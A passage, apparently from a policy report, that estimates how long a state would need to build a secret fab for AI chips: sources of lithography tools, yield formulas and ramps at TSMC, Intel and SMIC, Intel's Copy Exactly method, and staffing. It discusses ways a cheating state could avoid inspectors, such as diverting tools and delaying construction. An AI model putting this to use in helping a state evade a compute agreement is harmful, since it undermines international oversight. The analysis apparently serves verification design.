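In September 1988 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena presented the first samples of the chip to East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker. They came about two and a half years after the crash programme began and eleven years after the original decision. The Dresden centre made only tens of thousands of the chips before the programme collapsed along with the state in 1990. By then the leading Japanese makers were producing millions a month.

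By the usual estimates, East Germany invested about 14 billion marks in microelectronics in the second half of the 1980s and spent a similar amount on research. These totals cover the whole industry, not just the one chip. In October 1989 the head of the state planning commission, Gerhard Schürer, told the country's leaders that its microelectronic products cost several times as much to make as those abroad. Keeping them in use required more than 3 billion marks a year in subsidies.

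East Germany needed cheap chips for its factories and exports, and by that standard the programme failed. A state making AI chips in secret could accept very high costs, and even tens of thousands of working AI processors would be useful to it. But a die the size of the H100's has more than ten times the area of a typical one-megabit memory die, so the same density of defects would ruin a much larger share of them. The East German case also suggests that a state may show a working chip years before it can make many, and the 2028 and 2030 dates for the Shenzhen machine are only for samples.

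### China's own DUV machines

China is further along with immersion DUV. In a 2015 roadmap, the government aimed to have domestic immersion machines in production by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, began producing immersion machines in July 2026, according to Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. The company, which the government founded in 2023, has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng, a lithography start-up linked to SiCarrier, and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's oldest lithography company.

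Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines by the end of July and that chipmakers were testing them for 28 nm production. Potkin's source said the Chinese machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts similarly said that chipmakers need a machine that aligns layers accurately and stays reliable over thousands of wafers, and that a handful of deliveries doesn't prove the Chinese machine can do this.

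Ahn said in October 2026 that China had announced a similar type of DUV machine a few years earlier, but that he had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

Five machines a year is a small number for China's chip industry but could be plenty for a secret fab. If a 7 nm process without EUV needs 40 immersion exposures per wafer, a line of 2,000 wafer starts per month would need 80,000 exposures a month. A Chinese machine that prints 150 wafers an hour, about half the rate of ASML's newer models, and runs 70% of the time could make about 76,000, so two machines would be enough. This assumes that the machine is accurate enough for 7 nm, which is much more demanding than the 28 nm process it is being tested for. If it isn't, the state could use it to make 28 nm chips, but would then need a larger cluster that uses more power.

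The Chinese machines also appear to rely on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that Zeiss made the projection lenses in Yuliangsheng's machine, which SMIC and Huawei are both testing. Zeiss says ASML is its only customer for such optics. If the report is right, China can assemble an immersion machine but still depends on diverted optics, and production could stop when the lenses run out. An agreement that tracked lenses and mirrors as well as complete machines would make this kind of copying much harder.

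Money has not removed that dependence. The House committee estimates that China's main state chip fund has raised about $100 billion for the whole industry over three rounds since 2014. The committee also says Chinese toolmakers may already have as much capital as they can use. A smaller country would start with less money and fewer suppliers, and none has recently developed an immersion machine from scratch.

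### How many years each source would take

The estimates below run from the decision to obtain a tool until the state has a machine fit for production, except where the table gives a date for first chips. They are judgements based on few cases, most of them Chinese. China has a separate column, the third, because it has already done much of the work.

| Source | Years from the decision | Years for China from late 2026 | Basis |
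|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting DUV and other tools | 1–3; no estimate if inspectors track every machine | 0–2, on the same condition | Growth of Huawei's network, 2022–24 |
| Diverting an EUV machine | No estimate | No estimate | No confirmed case |
| Copying immersion DUV, with some foreign parts | 6–10 | 1–4 | Recruitment from 2019, first deliveries in 2026, further testing |
| Copying EUV, with some foreign parts | 9–11 to first chips; 15–17 or more to regular production | 2–4 to first chips; 8–10 or more to regular production | Shenzhen prototype, ASML's record, the experts Jo quotes |
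| Developing immersion DUV with no foreign parts | 12–20 | 3–8 | Roadmap of 2015, continued use of Zeiss lenses |
| Developing EUV with no foreign parts | More than 20 | More than 10 | ASML's 18 years from prototype to commercial chips, plus earlier research |

The figures for DUV without foreign parts are the least certain, because no one outside the project knows how close China is to making lenses as good as Zeiss's. The estimate of 3–8 years assumes that China can already make usable lenses and mainly needs to improve them.

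An experienced state would need two and a half to four and a half years to build a secret fab. Using diverted tools might not change that, because they could arrive during construction. If the state first had to copy or develop its lithography machines, the schedule would depend on how long that took. The state could then put off construction for years without delaying the fab. If it did, inspectors looking for construction would have nothing to find until the tool programme was nearly complete.

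## How long before a new fab makes enough working chips?

If a state copied one of its existing production lines machine for machine, the new fab might match that line's yield within months of its first wafers. A state making chips at a node for the first time would more likely need two to four years of trial runs. This stage is unusually hard for AI chips because their dies are so large.

### Two formulas for yield

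Suppose that chip-killing defects land on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre. A die of area A then catches AD defects on average. Divide the die into n tiny squares, each too small to hold more than one defect. Each square has a probability AD/n of catching one, so the chance that all n squares escape is (1 − AD/n)<sup>n</sup>. As the squares shrink, this approaches the Poisson model:

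yield = e<sup>−AD</sup>

The H100's processor die has an area of 8.14 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a die has 0.814 defects on average, and 44% of dies work. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the average is 4.07, and only 1.7% work. A fivefold increase in defects therefore cuts the number of working dies by a factor of 26. For a phone chip with a die of 1 square centimetre, the same increase cuts the share of working dies only from 90% to 61%.

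Real defects tend to cluster, because a scratch or a burst of particles puts many in one place. This leaves more dies untouched for the same average density. Engineers allow for it by letting D vary from place to place according to a gamma distribution and averaging the Poisson formula over it. The result is the negative binomial model:

yield = (1 + AD/α)<sup>−α</sup>

The number α describes the clustering. A small α means heavy clustering, and a very large α gives the Poisson result again. Chipmakers fit α to their own wafers. Values of 2 or 3 are common, and the table uses 2.

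| Defects per sq cm | 8.14 sq cm die, Poisson | 8.14 sq cm die, clustered | 4 sq cm die, Poisson | 1 sq cm die, Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 51% | 67% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 30% | 45% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 11% | 14% | 61% |
| 1.0 | 0.03% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 37% |

The two formulas nearly agree for a mature process but differ sixfold at 0.5 defects per square centimetre. A new fab would start at the high-defect end of the table, so nobody could predict its early output of large dies with much confidence.

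Both formulas also simplify what a defect is. A particle ruins a chip only if it lands where it can break a wire or connect two wires, so engineers calculate the "critical area" that is vulnerable to defects of each size. They usually treat defects as discs, but *Issues on the Size and Outline of Killer Defects* (Hess and Weiland, 1996) found that most real defects have irregular outlines.

Some failures depend little on a chip's area. A modern chip contains billions of tiny vertical connections between layers, and a process that forms them badly will ruin chips even in a spotless cleanroom. Semiconductor Digest's *A new paradigm for evaluating IC yield loss* estimates that losses tied to particular features, such as these connections, began to dominate at the 180 nm node, more than 20 years ago. An unfamiliar process is likely to have many such faults, and the yield may be zero until engineers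 fix the worst of them.

Whole wafers fail too. If a process has 1,400 steps and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the wafer, only about a quarter of the wafers will reach the end. According to *21st Century Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998), 40% of Intel's wafers made it through production in 1975, and 40% of the dies on those wafers worked, so Intel got working chips from only 16% of the dies it started. By 1997, 90% of its wafers made it through and 85% of the dies on them worked.

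### Smaller dies and spare cores

The earlier wafer counts are based on a yield of 60%. Under the Poisson model, an H100-sized die reaches that yield only at about 0.06 defects per square centimetre, which is lower than the lowest figure TSMC has reported for its 7 nm or 5 nm processes. A chipmaker can still reach 60% by using partly faulty dies.

AI processors suit this well because they consist largely of identical blocks. The H100's die has 144 of them, and Nvidia sells the chip with 132 switched on, so up to 12 can be faulty. If, for illustration, these blocks cover 60% of the die and everything else must be perfect, the yield depends on the remaining 40% of the area, because almost no die has more than 12 faulty blocks at the defect densities considered here. Tolerating faulty blocks then raises the yield from 44% to 72% at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and from 1.7% to 20% at 0.5.

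Splitting the processor into smaller dies helps in a similar way. If the H100's die were split into two halves, 13% of the halves would work at 0.5 defects per square centimetre. With four quarter-sized dies, 36% would. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* identifies joining small dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese companies to get reasonable yields, and Huawei has already moved in that direction with the Ascend 950. The gain depends on testing each die before packaging. If a state packaged untested halves in pairs, both would have to work, and the yield would fall back to 1.7%.

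A state could combine these methods and also run weak dies at a lower clock speed instead of discarding them. Each method reduces performance somewhat or makes packaging harder. Together, they could allow a process that has no realistic chance of making perfect H100s to produce usable but slower chips.

### How engineers raise yield

Raising yield is a cycle of trial and correction. Engineers run a batch of wafers, test the dies and map the failures. A ring of dead dies at the wafer's edge suggests one cause, and a repeated failure at the same point on every die suggests another. They cut open some failed dies and examine them under an electron microscope. They then change a recipe, repair a machine or alter the chip's layout, and run another batch to see whether the change worked.

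They can do this only a few times a year, because a wafer takes months to get through the fab. Yinug's *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* (2021) gives the Semiconductor Industry Association's figures of about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. If finding the fault and deciding on a fix takes another four weeks, a year has room for about three loops at the average cycle time and two or three for an advanced chip.

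Engineers can learn faster on older nodes because these have fewer layers. Each layer needs at least one mask, the stencil that carries its pattern. Cutress (2019), in *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*, gives 30–40 masks for 28 nm, 90–95 for TSMC's 7 nm process, and 75–80 for 5 nm with EUV, which would have needed more than 110 without it. The next table assumes a day and a half per mask, which gives roughly the cycle times Yinug reports. It also assumes four weeks of analysis per loop.

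| Process | Masks | Weeks per wafer | Full loops a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 30–40 | 6–9 | 4–5 |
| 7 nm without EUV | 90–95 | 19–20 | 2 |
| 5 nm with EUV | 75–80 | 16–17 | 2–3 |
| 5 nm without EUV | 110 or more | 24 or more | Fewer than 2 |

Chipmakers start new wafers every week, each batch with a different change, without waiting for earlier loops to finish. Results therefore arrive steadily, even though each comes from a wafer started months earlier. Chipmakers also run partial loops, so a wafer that tests only one metal layer can skip the transistors and finish in days. *Determination of Defect Size Distributions Based on Electrical Measurements* (Hess and Weiland, 1997) describes one such test pattern, a "harp" of parallel lines with no transistors. Engineers detect a broken line when current can't flow along it, and a short circuit when current flows between neighbouring lines.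 The measurements give the number and sizes of the defects.

Partial loops let engineers correct most single-step faults without waiting for a finished chip. They can't find every fault, because a layer that is flawless alone may fail on top of uneven layers.

According to EmbeddedRelated, wafers in a commercial fab spend most of their time waiting for a machine, because the fab keeps its expensive tools as busy as it can. A state that cared more about speed than cost could also keep enough tools free that test wafers never had to wait.

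A new chip design may also need several rounds of testing and correction. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of chip projects worked on the first attempt and 75% finished late. A design-software vendor sponsored the survey, and the designs were mostly made in established fabs. In a new fab, engineers would also have to work out whether a chip failed because of its design or the manufacturing process. A state could avoid this by starting with a design that already worked on the same process elsewhere.

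### TSMC's defect densities

TSMC publishes more about its defects than most chipmakers do, and its record shows how quickly the best chipmaker can reduce them. In December 2019, when its 5 nm process was in trial production, TSMC reported that about 80% of the dies of a small test chip worked. Cutress calculated the chip's area as 17.9 square millimetres and inferred a defect density of 1.27 per square centimetre. In August 2020, TSMC gave the density as 0.10 to 0.11, according to *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* (Cutress, 2020).

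For an H100-sized die, that drop raises the yield from one working processor in 500 wafers to about 27 per wafer. The defect density halved between three and four times in eight months. That is only enough time for about two full loops, so most of the improvement must have come from overlapping batches and partial loops. The true pace may have been a little slower, because chipmakers prepare conference papers months ahead and the first measurement was probably taken before December.

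TSMC's original 7 nm process, which used no EUV, had reached 0.09 defects per square centimeter three quarters after volume production began. Lacking EUV would therefore not by itself give a secret fab poor yields.

The latest comparison, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* (April 2025), reports that TSMC's 2 nm process had fewer defects two quarters before mass production than its 3, 5 and 7 nm processes had at the same stage. Tom's Hardware later reported that volume production began on schedule in the last quarter of 2025. TSMC attributes its fast learning to two advantages that a secret fab would lack: high production volume and a variety of customers' chips, whose different designs expose different faults.

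### Slower ramps at Intel and SMIC

Intel was three years late in mass-producing its 10 nm chips, despite having money, staff, decades of experience and full support from toolmakers. It originally planned to sell the chips, which are roughly as dense as TSMC's 7 nm ones, in 2016. It shipped a small number in 2018 and reached volume production only in 2019. The company had aimed for an unusually large increase in density without EUV, and its chief executive blamed the delay on yield problems caused by printing some layers in as many as five or six exposures.

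This kind of trouble can appear suddenly. In discussing SMIC's newest process, Tom's Hardware notes that flaws in the transistors tend to degrade a chip gradually, but yield in the metal wiring can collapse once the exposures drift too far out of alignment. A state working near the limit of its machines could get good yields one month and almost no working chips the next.

SMIC is the closest real case to a state making 7 nm chips under restrictions, but its yields are uncertain. In November 2024, TrendForce's *Huawei Set to Mass-Produce Ascend 910C AI Chips by Early 2025* (2024) relayed a report that about 20% of the chips worked. Three months later, the *Financial Times* reported a yield of nearly 40%, citing unnamed industry sources. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) describes that as double the level of a year earlier. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits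 40% yield, turns profitable*, add that Huawei was aiming for 60%. Wccftech quotes analysts at the bank Mizuho who put SMIC's 2025 yield at about 30%.

None of these is a published measurement. Huawei may have been selling 910Cs containing TSMC dies while its sources described SMIC's progress. The table shows the defect densities calculated from the reported yields, using the Poisson model and the 910C's die area of 6.65 square centimetres. The reports don't say whether dies with disabled cores counted as working. If they did, the true densities are higher.

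| Process or chip | Date | Defects per sq cm | Yield at 8.14 sq cm | How it is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 5 nm, trial production | December 2019 | 1.27 | 0.003% | Cutress's inference from a test chip |
| TSMC 7 nm | 2019 | 0.09 | 48% | Company figure |
| TSMC 5 nm | August 2020 | 0.10–0.11 | 41–44% | Company figure |
| Intel 18A, before volume production | Late summer 2024 | Below 0.40 | Above 4% | Company figure |
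| Huawei Ascend, 20% yield | Early 2024 | 0.24 | 14% | Unnamed sources |
| Huawei Ascend, 40% yield | February 2025 | 0.14 | 33% | Unnamed sources |
| Huawei Ascend, 30% yield | 2025 | 0.18 | 23% | Analysts' estimate |

SMIC had been shipping 7 nm-class chips since 2022. Even if the 40% figure is right, it still had more defects after more than two years than TSMC had within nine months of volume production. The lack of EUV can't be the only cause, since TSMC had none at that node either. Patel and colleagues also blame export controls, the immature process and the size of the dies.

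Ahmad and Wagner, in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026), took apart a phone processor of about 140 square millimetres made on SMIC's newer N+3 process. They found N+3 about as dense as TSMC's 6 nm process, but less mature and more complex. *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (TechInsights, March 2026) predicted that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre chips, because too few of their much larger dies would work.

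Epoch AI, however, attributes the Ascend 950's dies to N+3 and expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million of those chips in 2026. Huawei could reach that output even with a low yield. The chips need 2.14 million working dies, and each wafer holds 143 dies. If only 10% of the dies worked, SMIC would have to start about 12,500 wafers a month, well below the 20,000 that Patel and colleagues thought it might allocate to Ascends. High output is therefore weak evidence of a high yield. TechInsights was probably too quick to treat a low yield as fatal, at least for a company with this much state support.

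### Copying a line that already works

A state that already has a working line can try to skip most of this learning. Intel developed the standard method for doing so after problems in the 1980s, when it let each factory improve a new process while installing it. At the 1-micron generation, its second and third factories made so many changes that they spent months catching up with the first. At the next generation, a new factory took about a year to match the yield of the development line. *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (Gasser, 1998) attributes this to uncontrolled changes by engineers.

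Intel's answer was a policy called "Copy Exactly", described in STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk from Stanford's entrepreneurship centre. The policy required every factory to have the same equipment, recipes and air conditioning, and even the same paint and tiles. An Intel leader recalls imposing it on a meeting of 21 people by giving himself 22 votes. Engineers objected because they wanted to adjust their own machines.

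The policy was so strict because nobody could list everything that affected the result. The length of a cooling hose had once caused a catastrophic failure, and air pressure and the temperature of rinse water also mattered. Engineers compared each new line with the original at four levels: the settings and supplies going into every machine, the film or pattern that came out, simple test structures, and the finished chips. If something differed, they had to find the cause rather than compensate by adjusting another setting, since that might disturb something they weren't measuring.

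It worked very well for Intel. At the 0.5-micron generation, two new factories matched the development line's yield from the start, and by the 0.25-micron generation Intel expected a match from the first trial wafer. When a subtle fault appeared in the metal wiring, engineers traced it within a week to a typing error in a recipe, because so little else could have been different. All of this evidence comes from Intel, whose 1990s processes were far simpler than a 7 nm one, but the logic should apply even more strongly to a process with more steps.

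For a state duplicating its own line, the time to good yield could shrink to one or two wafer cycles plus the time to match the machines. But there are three conditions that a secret fab might not meet:

- **Identical tools.** The state would need the same models, with the same parts and software. A fab assembled from second-hand, diverted and home-made machines is not a copy of anything. Intel even freezes the design of spare parts once it has approved them, according to WikiChip, so a substitute part from another supplier would break the match.
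- **Constant contact.** Intel's engineers audited both lines and introduced each change at every site within about a week. A secret fab run this way would remain closely tied to a declared one.
- **A good original.** Copying reproduces the parent line's faults. A perfect duplicate of a line that yields 20% also yields 20%.

Copy Exactly also doesn't help a state that hasn't yet developed its process, because development requires the experiments that the method forbids.

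### Learning at low volume, without the toolmakers

A line starting 2,000 wafers a month would give engineers plenty of defects to study but less opportunity to run experiments. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, each wafer carries about 70 defects, which comes to some 140,000 a month. Fabs usually move wafers in lots of 25, so this line would have 80 lots a month. If it set aside a quarter of them, it could test 20 changes a month, while a fab starting 50,000 wafers a month could test hundreds and still sell almost everything it made.

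Faults are also harder to trace in a small fab because it has fewer machines to compare. In a large fab, engineers often find a fault by noticing that every bad wafer went through the same etching machine. They can't do this if the fab has only one etching machine, because the good wafers went through it too. This is partly offset by not having to make several machines produce matching results.

Losing the toolmakers' help would probably hurt more. Their engineers know how the same machine behaves in dozens of other fabs and help customers develop recipes. Patel and colleagues say that Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron taught CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, parts of its manufacturing process. Without that help, a secret fab's staff would have to rediscover settings that other companies already know, and how long this took would depend on their experience. A shortage of good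 inspection tools would add more rounds of trial and error.

No one has measured how much these handicaps slow learning, but SMIC gives a rough lower limit on the slowdown. Its large dies still seem to yield much less than TSMC's, even though it has had large volumes, many customers and at least some foreign servicing. A small, isolated fab new to the same node is unlikely to do better.

### Yields that only a state would accept

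A company needs enough working chips to cover its costs. Huawei's Ascend line reportedly became profitable for the first time at a yield of nearly 40%, which suggests that Huawei kept making the chips at a loss when the yield was 20%. Patel and colleagues write that ASML's older immersion machines can make 7 nm chips, and probably denser ones, if someone is willing to ignore or subsidise low yield and slow production.

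At a 5% yield, a wafer gives about three H100-sized processors, which would cost about $5,600 each at TSMC's price of $17,500 a wafer. Even if a secret fab's wafers cost five times as much, each processor would cost $28,000 before memory and packaging, less than the $31,000 market price of a finished H100. At that yield, the line would take 16 months to make 100,000 processors, compared with 1.3 months at a 60% yield.

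If technicians test processor dies before packaging them, the defective ones don't waste any memory. So if the supply of HBM limits output, a state has little reason to spend another year improving its processor yield. But a state making its own HBM would have to raise its HBM yield too. Memory dies are small, so a larger share of them work, but a stack of eight fails if any layer does. If each layer bonds successfully 95% of the time, only 66% of stacks survive.

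A fab can't make up for a very low yield by running longer. At a yield of 1.7%, making 100,000 processors would take almost four years, by which time some of the first would have worn out. Chips from a dirty process also tend to fail sooner, because a defect too small to make a chip fail its first test can still make it fail after months of heat. A state could sensibly begin production at a yield of 5% to 20% while its engineers kept working on the process.

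The estimates below measure time from when the first wafers pass through the whole process. They are judgements, and only those in the first and last rows have much evidence behind them.

| Starting point | Time needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate of the state's own line, with identical tools | 3–12 months to match the original | Intel's transfers in the 1990s, one or two modern wafer cycles |
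| A node the state knows, on different tools | 1–2 years | Intel's transfers before it copied exactly, allowance for missing vendors |
| First attempt at 28 nm | 1–2 years | Loops about twice as fast as at 7 nm |
| First attempt at 7 nm without EUV | 2–4 years to reach 5–40% on large dies | SMIC since 2022, Intel's 10 nm delay, the three years from Rapidus's pilot line to its planned AI chips |

An experienced state would need an estimated two and a half to four and a half years to build a secret fab and start production. Raising yield would extend that to about three to five and a half years if the state duplicated a line it already ran. The estimate for a newcomer, four and a half to seven years, is based on the schedules of Rapidus and Tata. Rapidus's schedule already includes years of trial runs, so adding the full two to four years for raising yield would count much of the same work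 twice.

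## Could a secret fab find enough experienced engineers?

A state that already runs advanced fabs could staff a small secret one with a few hundred of its own people. A newcomer would have to hire experienced engineers abroad or spend years training its own.

### Who works in a fab

TSMC planned about 1,600 jobs at its first Arizona fab, with a capacity of 20,000 wafer starts per month, and about 1,700 jobs at Kumamoto, with a capacity of 55,000. At Arizona's ratio, a line with 2,000 wafer starts per month would employ about 160 people. It would need more than that, because even a small fab needs specialists in every kind of manufacturing step, and keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people.

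Neither plan counts the engineers who developed the process, since TSMC does that work in Taiwan. SMIC's research staff gives a better idea of how many that takes. SMIC had 2,335 research and development staff in 2020, according to Global Times' *SMIC announces resignation of core technical personnel*. They made up 13.5% of its workforce, which implies a total of about 17,300 employees, and they were working on several processes at once.

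Chipmakers rarely publish headcounts by role, so the numbers below are illustrative judgements. They are for a 7 nm line that starts 2,000 wafers per month and runs continuously without help from toolmakers.

| Group | Main work | People | How hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process integration | Decide how all the steps fit together | 20–40 | Very hard |
| Lithography | Keep patterns sharp and layers aligned | 20–40 | Very hard |
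| Yield analysis and measurement | Find out why dies fail | 30–50 | Hard |
| Etching, deposition and other steps | Develop and adjust each machine's recipes | 60–100 | Hard |
| Equipment maintenance | Repair and recalibrate machines | 80–120 | Hard without toolmakers |
| Technicians and operators | Run the machines and move wafers | 100–150 | Months of training |
| Building services | Supply water, gases and power | 50–80 | Other industries have similar staff |

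The total is 360–580 people, most of whom a state could train or borrow from other industries. The senior engineers in the first three groups are the hardest to replace. A change to one etching step can ruin a metal layer that the fab adds weeks later, and engineers learn to anticipate such problems by taking a process from its first wafers to production. A chipmaker does that only once every few years, so few engineers have done it often. A secret 7 nm fab might need 50 to 100 people with that experience.

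Adding more people would not make up for a lack of experience. SMIC cut its research staff by 8% between 2019 and 2020 while its total workforce grew by 10%, as Caixin Global's *Key Researcher Leaves Chinese Mainland's Leading Chipmaker* (2021) reports. SMIC was developing its 7 nm process at the time.

### What weapons designers couldn't write down

Whether staff are a bottleneck depends on how much of their knowledge a newcomer could get from documents. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully put into words or diagrams. If a generation of designers retired without training successors, the next would have to reinvent much of the work.

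Their first evidence is that the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, badly underestimated the work involved. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years his laboratory at Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000. The extra work was mostly practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

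MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with American nuclear weapons designers in the late 1980s. It reports that a newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer estimated that the whole country had about fifty good designers. Another had tried to write down everything he knew in a classified textbook and given up.

Other countries' nuclear weapons programmes also support this. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five years, even though it had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. Before 1991 Iraq bought much of the equipment it needed, but Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, write that it also needed time to learn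 to operate it.

MacKenzie acknowledges weaknesses in this evidence. Much of the time countries took went into producing plutonium or uranium rather than designing bombs. The designers were also resisting a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to stress skills that only testing could maintain. The Soviet Union, France and China all succeeded without much personal contact with earlier designers, and every country's first test seems to have worked. The history is good evidence that a lack of experience delays a determined state by years, but not that it can stop one.

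A fab should be easier to learn from than a bomb programme in one respect, because it can test thousands of dies a month. Weapons designers had few tests and could not put instruments where they most wanted them. The machines a chipmaker buys also have a great deal of other people's knowledge built into them.

But judgement matters most when a design has little room for error. The designers agreed that a crude, heavy bomb tolerates errors. A 7 nm process without EUV tolerates few, and a fab has to repeat hundreds of steps on every wafer, while a bomb has to work only once. Even Intel could not list everything that made its own processes work.

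### Liang Mong-song at SMIC

If chipmaking knowledge passes mainly through people, hiring the right people should help a company advance faster. The best-known case is Liang Mong-song, who joined TSMC in 1992. According to The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC's Traitor, From Samsung's Mercenary to China's Semiconductor Hero*, he played a significant part in helping it overtake IBM at the 130 nm node. He later ran research at Samsung. TSMC sued him over its trade secrets, and Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015.

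In October 2017, SMIC announced that Liang would become its co-chief executive (SMIC, 2017). SMIC began mass-producing 14 nm chips about two years later. Liang offered to resign in December 2020, in a letter translated in Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*. He wrote that he had led more than 2,000 engineers in advancing SMIC's process technology from 28 nm to 7 nm in three years, and that trial production at 7 nm could start in April 2021.

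TechInsights identified a 7 nm-class SMIC chip in July 2022, in a Bitcoin-mining machine that had apparently been on sale for a year. SMIC therefore took between 20 and 32 months to get from 14 nm production to 7 nm-class chips. TSMC had taken about 33 months from 16 nm to 7 nm. The comparison overstates SMIC's relative speed, because TSMC reached high-volume production in that time, while TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process* judged SMIC's 7 nm capacity very limited. Some observers also doubted the 7 nm label, and eeNews Europe's *SMIC doesn't know whether co-CEO will resign* placed the process SMIC was preparing in 2020 closer to 10 nm.

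Sources disagree about how much of this was Liang's doing. An analyst quoted in Fortune's *Shares of China's chief chipmaker plunge after co-CEO departs without warning* (2020) credited him with the 14 nm process and expected a setback if he left. The shares fell almost 10%, which suggests investors agreed, but he stayed, so the prediction was never tested. Business Next, a Taiwanese magazine, goes further and says he pushed Samsung past TSMC almost single-handedly.

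That is hard to reconcile with Wccftech's report that he brought about 200 engineers with him from Samsung to SMIC. SMIC also had capable people before he arrived. Yicai Global's *SMIC's Key Technical Researcher Quits Chinese Chipmaker* says that Wu Jingang, who had worked there since 2001, led the development of its first process with FinFETs, the upright transistors used from 14 nm onwards. TechInsights says SMIC had been working on 7 nm for many years. SMIC's founding team came from TSMC, according to Verdict, so the company relied on Taiwanese experience from the start.

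Another TSMC veteran had much less success. Chiang Shang-yi, once Liang's superior there, became chief executive of HSMC, a start-up in Wuhan that planned to make advanced chips. *SMIC Management Team Undergoes Shakeup* (Patterson, 2020) reports that HSMC ran out of cash. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about engineering, but it does show that an experienced leader can't replace the rest of a chip company. Liang, by contrast, had a working fab, thousands of engineers and access to most foreign tools.

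A group of perhaps 200 experienced people can probably save a capable chipmaker years. They are also cheap compared with machines. Wccftech's *China's Top Chipmaker SMIC Loses Vice Chairman* reports that SMIC paid Liang $1.3 million for 2020 and bought him a home worth $3.4 million. Paying 100 engineers as much as he earned would cost $130 million a year, about a fifth of the estimated price of a 7 nm line. A secret fab would have more difficulty finding 100 such people who are willing to come, but China's recruitment of former ASML engineers suggests that a rich state can find some.

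### TSMC's staff in Arizona

TSMC's Arizona fab is the reverse case, because the company had the process and the experts but had to work where few people had built a fab. In July 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the start of production would slip from 2024 to 2025. He blamed a shortage of workers skilled in installing equipment in a chip plant and said TSMC was sending experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local ones. The company reportedly sought about 500 visas for them. Arizona's construction unions said the shortage was an excuse to bring in cheaper labour.

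In December 2023 China Electronics News instead blamed the delay on friction between TSMC's corporate culture and its Western staff, and doubted that the fab could start production by the end of 2024. Production began in late 2024, earlier than Liu had warned. About half of the 2,200 people working for TSMC in Arizona that summer had come from Taiwan, according to the *New York Times*. TSMC had also sent many of its new American engineers to Taiwan for a year or more of training.

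Once the machines were in place, the process transferred well. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, who ran TSMC's American business, said that the share of working chips in the American fab's early production was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. The skills shortage that TSMC complained of was in installation, and it caused a delay of months rather than years because the company could fly in hundreds of people who had done the work before. A secret fab in a country without such people would have no similar way to fill the gap.

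Rapidus also relied on personal contact. Before it had a fab, it sent well over 100 engineers to work beside IBM's researchers in Albany, New York. They came back with a process that made working transistors within months, but IBM does not mass-produce chips, so it could not teach them how. Rapidus later had trouble with memory and yield, as one would expect if the tacit knowledge argument is right.

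### States that already have fabs

None of this would hold back an established chipmaking country much, because its companies already employ the people it needs. The illustrative 360–580 staff would be 2–3% of SMIC's 2020 workforce, and the 50–100 senior engineers would be 2–4% of its researchers. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are several times larger than SMIC.

But the advantage depends on the node. Japan has excellent toolmakers and many experienced engineers, but its companies stopped developing advanced processors at around 40 nm. At 7 nm it would be closer to a newcomer than to Taiwan or South Korea, which is why Rapidus went to IBM for help. The United States has fewer engineers with recent experience of advanced processors than Taiwan, and most of them work for Intel.

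Taking a few per cent of the staff could still hurt the declared fabs, because a secret project would want the best people. The remaining engineers could probably keep a mature process running, since much of that work is routine. In newer processes, yield would improve more slowly, and the next node would be delayed. SMIC said that Wu's resignation in 2021 had no significant effect on its research, but companies usually say this, and one resignation is weak evidence of what losing fifty engineers would do.

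An agreement that stopped companies from making AI chips or developing new nodes might unintentionally reduce the harm to declared fabs from losing these engineers, since many of them would have less to do. Former colleagues might still notice their absence, and any of the secret fab's several hundred staff could become an informant.

Over a longer period, the same restrictions would make it harder for the cheating state to find experienced engineers. MacKenzie expected that after a long enough pause, even countries with complete records would need considerable effort to rebuild a nuclear arsenal. The number of good American nuclear weapon designers had already fallen from a peak of about eighty in 1976 to about fifty in the late 1980s. Experience at 7 nm and below would presumably fade similarly if every such fab closed, but not if those fabs kept making phone chips.

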